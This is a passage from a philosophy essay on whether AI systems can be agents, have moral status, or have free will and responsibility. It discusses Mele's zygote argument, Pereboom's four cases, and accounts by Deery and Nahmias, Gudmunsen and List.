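The work describes increasingly demanding forms of agency, beginning with intentional agency. A system with reflective agency can also consider its beliefs, desires and intentions and endorse or reject them. A system with rational agency can assess whether it has good reasons for them. Making a torpedo hit more ships would bring it no closer to robust agency, but a robot that could question whether it should be carrying butter at all would have made some progress, even if it were clumsy.

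Long, Sebo and colleagues connect this to moral status because a being with desires may have interests that others can respect or frustrate, whether or not it feels anything. Some moral philosophers also hold that we owe respect to any being that can act on reasons. Others reply that an unfulfilled desire can't harm a being that feels nothing, because nothing can go well or badly for it. Long, Sebo and colleagues don't claim to settle this, but they argue that there is a realistic chance both that robust agency is enough for moral status and that some AI systems will have such agency in the near future, so developers should prepare.

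Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that robust agency is enough for moral status, and a 30% chance to the claim that a particular model has robust agency. If the two claims are independent, there is a 9% chance that the model matters morally because of its agency. That might be enough to justify precautions that take little effort. Someone who thinks moral status requires feeling would put the first figure close to zero, and better evidence of planning would then barely change the result.

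The interpretationist's account of desire makes the second figure easier to raise and the first harder to defend. If "Andon-E wants to deliver the butter" is true just because it helps us predict what the robot will do, then the robot may already have intentional agency. But it is hard to believe that we wrong the robot by hiding the butter. Anyone who ties moral status to desire therefore has to say what else a desire requires, and reflective agency is one answer. We would want to know whether the model could reject the errand after considering it. Its report that it endorses the errand would be weak evidence, because training can produce that report with or without any reflection.

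## The human being designed before birth

Nobody fully planned the homing robot's behaviour. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined the reverse, a human being whom somebody designed before birth. If having a designer prevents a system from being an agent, it should prevent this person from being one too. The story comes from the debate about free will, where the main question is whether the person is responsible for what he does.

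### Diana and Ernie

A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and she knows enough about both to work out what will follow from anything she does. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, inside a woman called Mary, and it grows into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie deliberates, judges that a certain act would be best and performs it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

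Ernie is an ordinary, reflective adult with excellent self-control. Nothing compels him to act, and Diana does nothing more after making the zygote. Tierney and Glick (2020), in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, discuss a later version in which the act is a theft. The man finds a wallet containing $500 and its owner's ID on a deserted street. He sees good reasons both to keep the money and to return it, thinks for a while, and keeps it.

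Mele's argument runs as follows:

- **Ernie's case.** Ernie is not responsible for keeping the money.
- **No difference.** In every way that matters to responsibility, Ernie is like an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
- **Conclusion.** So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for what they do.

Incompatibilists accept the conclusion. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, as long as they have abilities such as recognising reasons and acting on them. Ernie has these abilities, so his case is a problem for compatibilists. According to Kearns, the argument keeps Mele from endorsing compatibilism. In *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012), Kearns examines four ways of understanding the argument and concludes that it does not threaten compatibilism.

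Mickelson suggests that if Ernie is unfree, the reason may be constitutive luck rather than determinism, meaning that he did not create himself and had no say in what kind of person he started out as. The same is true of everyone, and it would still be true if the laws of physics allowed for chance events. On this explanation, nobody is free in any universe. The reply about evolution and upbringing also starts from the fact that we did not choose our starting goals, but it assumes that we are agents anyway.

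### Pereboom's four cases

The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues for a similar conclusion using four cases. In each, a man called Plum deliberates selfishly and decides to kill a man called White. Plum can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and he does not act from an irresistible desire.

- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists manipulate Plum directly when he is an adult, which leads him to reason selfishly and kill White.
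- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that he will often reason selfishly. They intend this to lead to the murder.
- **Case 3.** Plum's family and community train him strictly to reason in this way.
- **Case 4.** Plum grows up normally in a deterministic universe, and ordinary causes lead him to the same decision.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and that there is no relevant difference between each case and the next. For example, he thinks it doesn't matter whether the scientists program Plum a few seconds before the murder or forty years before. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom specifies that he means responsibility in the basic desert sense, in which a wrongdoer deserves blame simply for knowingly doing wrong. We might still have reason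 to blame Plum in order to change him or protect other people.

The four cases can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who is sure that Plum is responsible in Case 4 can work backward and conclude that he is responsible in Case 1. Unless we find a relevant difference between the cases, we have to judge Plum the same way in all four, but the cases don't establish whether he is responsible.

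In Case 3, we might blame Plum less if his community had drilled him in selfishness and punished every doubt. But parents who teach their daughter honesty also shape her character on purpose, and we still praise her as an adult for returning a wallet. Praise and blame seem to depend on whether the training left the child able to question it, which we can't learn from the trainer's intentions alone.

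### Does Ernie's history matter?

The hard-line reply to Mele is that Ernie is responsible. Harry Frankfurt took this view. He held, roughly, that people are responsible for acting on desires they identify with. A smoker who hates her craving may not identify with it, but Ernie could reflect on his desire for the money and approve of it. Frankfurt thought it didn't matter how Ernie came to be that way: "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts".

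An earlier example of Mele's counts against Frankfurt. Ann is a philosopher who loves working hard, while her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life. Their dean fails to persuade Beth to change, so he has scientists give her Ann's values. Beth is surprised to find she now loves working hard, but she fully endorses her new life. If only her present character counts, she is now as autonomous as Ann. Mele finds this hard to accept and concludes that autonomy depends partly on how a person acquired their values. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also include a historical condition. They hold that the process behind a person's action must be sensitive to reasons and be the person's own, which rules out processes installed by brainwashing.

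Fischer does not excuse Ernie, even though he is a historical theorist. The scientists replaced values that Beth already had, but Ernie did not yet exist when Diana acted, so he had no values for her to replace. For the same reason, Fischer thinks that Plum is responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1.

Fischer supports this with a case in which a couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie in the usual way in a deterministic universe, and he performs the act thirty years later. There is no special reason to excuse him, apart from determinism itself. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer adds that it would make no difference if John and Mary had intended him to perform that act. If their intentions are irrelevant, Diana's should be too.

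Fischer is probably right about intentions alone, as the example of the parents who left a piano open for their daughter suggests. But the parents could only hope that she would play, whereas Diana could ensure that the theft would happen.

### A table of circumstances

The soft-line reply accepts that Ernie is not responsible but denies that he is like everyone else. In 2017 the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias defended this reply by comparing the man Diana designed with Danny, an ordinary man in a deterministic universe who finds the same wallet and keeps the money. They argued that an act's causal source is the cause with the strongest connection to it. A connection is strong partly because it would hold under many changes in the circumstances.

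| Change in circumstances | Would the man's own decision still lead to the theft? | Would Diana's decision still lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | Yes | Yes |
| It snows | Yes | Yes |
| The wallet is a different colour | Yes | Yes |
| A police officer suddenly appears | No | Yes, because she would have planned for it |

The middle column is the same for Danny and Ernie. Diana's decision has the stronger connection to Ernie's theft, so she is its source. Danny's theft also has causes from before his birth, but they are blind and would not have adjusted to secure the theft if a police officer had been on the street. Danny's own decision is therefore the source of his theft, and he can be responsible for it.

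Tierney and Glick object that this account combines two measures of a cause's strength. Stability, which the table illustrates, is how many changes in circumstances the link between cause and effect would hold under. Reliability is how well different settings of the cause predict the effect when circumstances stay the same. The two can conflict, as when a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin's decision is more reliable because she can choose among many days and methods, and her choice predicts how the murder happens. The boss's decision is more stable because he can hire somebody else if she fails.

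If a causal source has to do best on both measures, neither of them is the source of the murder, and neither can be responsible. If doing best on one measure is enough, both are sources, which seems right. But then Ernie is also a source of the theft, because his decision predicts it as reliably as Diana's does. If only stability counts, the assassin is not responsible. A distracted driver who crashes at a pothole would also not be responsible, though clearly to blame, if the pothole would have caused a crash in a wider range of conditions than the distraction would.

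Deery and Nahmias could say that being a source is a matter of degree. Tierney and Glick reply that Danny and Ernie would then be sources to the same degree. Diana would be more responsible for the theft than Ernie, but this would not make him less responsible than Danny.

This objection seems right. A boss's ability to find another assassin doesn't excuse the one he hired. Similarly, Deery and Nahmias have found a real difference between Diana and blind causes, but it explains why we should blame Diana better than why we should excuse Ernie.

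A defender of Mele's argument can also replace Diana with a machine that formed by chance and happened to make the same zygote. This machine would not have planned for the police officer, so Deery and Nahmias would say that this Ernie can be responsible. Anyone who excused the original Ernie because he had no control over how he began will find that odd, since this Ernie has no more control than he did.

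The soft-line reply has other forms. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that determinism does not imply that perfect prediction is possible in a world with laws like ours. If so, Diana might be impossible even in a deterministic universe like ours. Huoranszki, in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, argues that our lack of control over our own zygotes undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions, which have nothing to do with determinism.

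### Ernie acts for reasons

Ernie acts, whether or not he is to blame. He keeps the wallet because he wants the money and believes he can have it by keeping the wallet. This satisfies Davidson's account of acting for a reason, so Ernie has intentional agency, and minimal agency too.

Diana's plan requires Ernie to deliberate and form intentions, so it would fail if having a designer stopped him from doing so. In Mele's story, the event she wants happens because Ernie judges, after rational deliberation, that the act would be best. Pereboom also describes Plum as deliberating and deciding, and denies only that he is responsible for the result. If the neuroscientists in Case 1 had moved Plum's arm directly, the killing would not have been his action, but the same would be true if a seizure had moved his arm, with no designer involved.

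If having a designer keeps a machine from being an agent, it should also keep Ernie from being one, which is hard to believe. Popa may be right that designers' goals help explain what a machine does, just as Diana's goal helps explain the theft, but keeping the money was still Ernie's goal. A critic could answer that Ernie has thoughts and feelings and the machine has none. That may be a good reason to treat them differently, but it concerns what they are like now, so the critic is no longer relying on the fact that the machine has a designer.

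### Can anyone design a responsible machine?

Design might still prevent a machine from being responsible. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots can't be morally responsible because other agents gave them their character. Gudmunsen rejects this as a general rule but defends a narrower version, on which somebody is not responsible for an act if another agent's action is the act's causal source. Gudmunsen takes the idea of a causal source from Deery and Nahmias but holds that only sources that are other agents can excuse, so the pothole does not excuse the driver. The other agent need not have intended the act.

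Most people pass this test. Parents choose to have a child, but random and evolutionary processes determine the child's genes. Even Swampman would pass, because the lightning that created him is not an agent. Gudmunsen accepts that someone raised in a cult might not be responsible in general, because other people could be the source of too many of their actions. A normal upbringing might make other people the source of a few habits or tastes, but that would not excuse the person's other actions.

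Gudmunsen thinks that all present machines fail the test. If their designers had wanted a different function, the machines would behave differently, and if conditions had been different, the designers would have changed the machines to suit them. Setting out to build an autonomous machine would not help, because the designers would still choose how it senses, moves and thinks. Gudmunsen suggests that engineers let artificial agents evolve, so that evolution becomes the source of what the agents do. But engineers would have to leave much more to evolution than they do now. The homing robot would probably fail the test, since people arranged so much of its evolution.

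This test depends on the notion of a causal source, so it faces Tierney and Glick's objection about how to weigh reliability against stability. Gudmunsen acknowledges the difficulty and thinks philosophers can solve it in principle, but doesn't try to do so.

Engineers also have much less control than Diana. She would have planned for the police officer, but Waymo's engineers don't know that a particular street will be closed next Tuesday. They may be the source of the driverless car's tendency to reroute. It is much less clear that they are the source of its left turn at the barrier, because they did nothing specifically to secure that turn. Gudmunsen argues that we can trace the details of a designed agent's actions back to the act of design. But we can also trace Danny's theft back to causes from before he was born, and on Deery and Nahmias's account those causes are not its source.

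Gudmunsen's focus on agents also has an awkward consequence. Suppose Beth passes through an electrical field that happens to give her Ann's values. Mele thinks this undermines her autonomy just as the scientists' intervention did. Gudmunsen accepts that it does not, because no agent caused the change, and compares it to other kinds of luck, such as where a person is born. But Beth has lost her old values just as suddenly and had just as little say in it. If the scientists wronged her, we have a reason to blame them, but that doesn't explain why their intervention would leave her less autonomous than the accident would.

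### Three conditions for free will

A different approach asks what a machine can do and ignores who made it. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, which he revised in March 2025, proposes that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
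- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The second condition seems to exclude any machine that runs a deterministic program. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose that a robot at a junction wants to reach the kitchen and believes that both corridors lead there. Its circuits could be in either of two states that fit this description, one leading to a left turn and the other to a right turn. Both turns are therefore possible given only what the robot wants and believes, although the exact state of its circuits allows only one. List thinks the description in terms of wants and beliefs is the relevant one, because explaining a choice means explaining why an agent took one option over another.

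Incompatibilists will object that the robot's circuits are in one exact state, however we describe them, and that this state allows only one future. The same is true of Ernie's brain. List can reply that economists and historians also explain choices without mentioning the exact states of people's brains. That is a good defence of such explanations, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks freedom requires more than one possible future at the most detailed level of description.

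Causal control requires that Ernie would not have kept the wallet without the intention to keep it, and that he would have kept it again with the same intention in similar circumstances. List argues that an intention can have this control even when a physical process in the brain carries it out, and that the same is true when a machine's circuits carry it out.

List would decide whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether the best explanation of it treats it as an agent making choices. A thermostat doesn't meet them, because a mechanical description explains it just as well and more simply. A chess computer doesn't either, because we can describe it as a rule that turns each position on the board into the next. The torpedo would presumably fail for the same reason. A system could meet the conditions if it were so complex that the only practical way to explain it was by its goals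 and beliefs. List thinks the success of an explanation can be evidence of a real capacity, even though his test seems to make free will depend on how good we are at explaining things.

List also considers the objection that a driverless car does nothing until somebody gives it a destination. He replies that a system could have free will while it is choosing and be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He adds that some machines could take more initiative, such as a drone that patrols a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody has defined for it.

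Ernie and Danny both meet all three conditions, because none of the conditions concerns a system's history. Pereboom would say that the conditions are therefore too weak for responsibility. List agrees that they are not enough, but his reason is that responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. A delivery robot that kept a lost wallet might meet all three conditions and still not deserve blame, if it could not understand that the money belonged to somebody else. Ernie did understand this, since he considered giving the money back.
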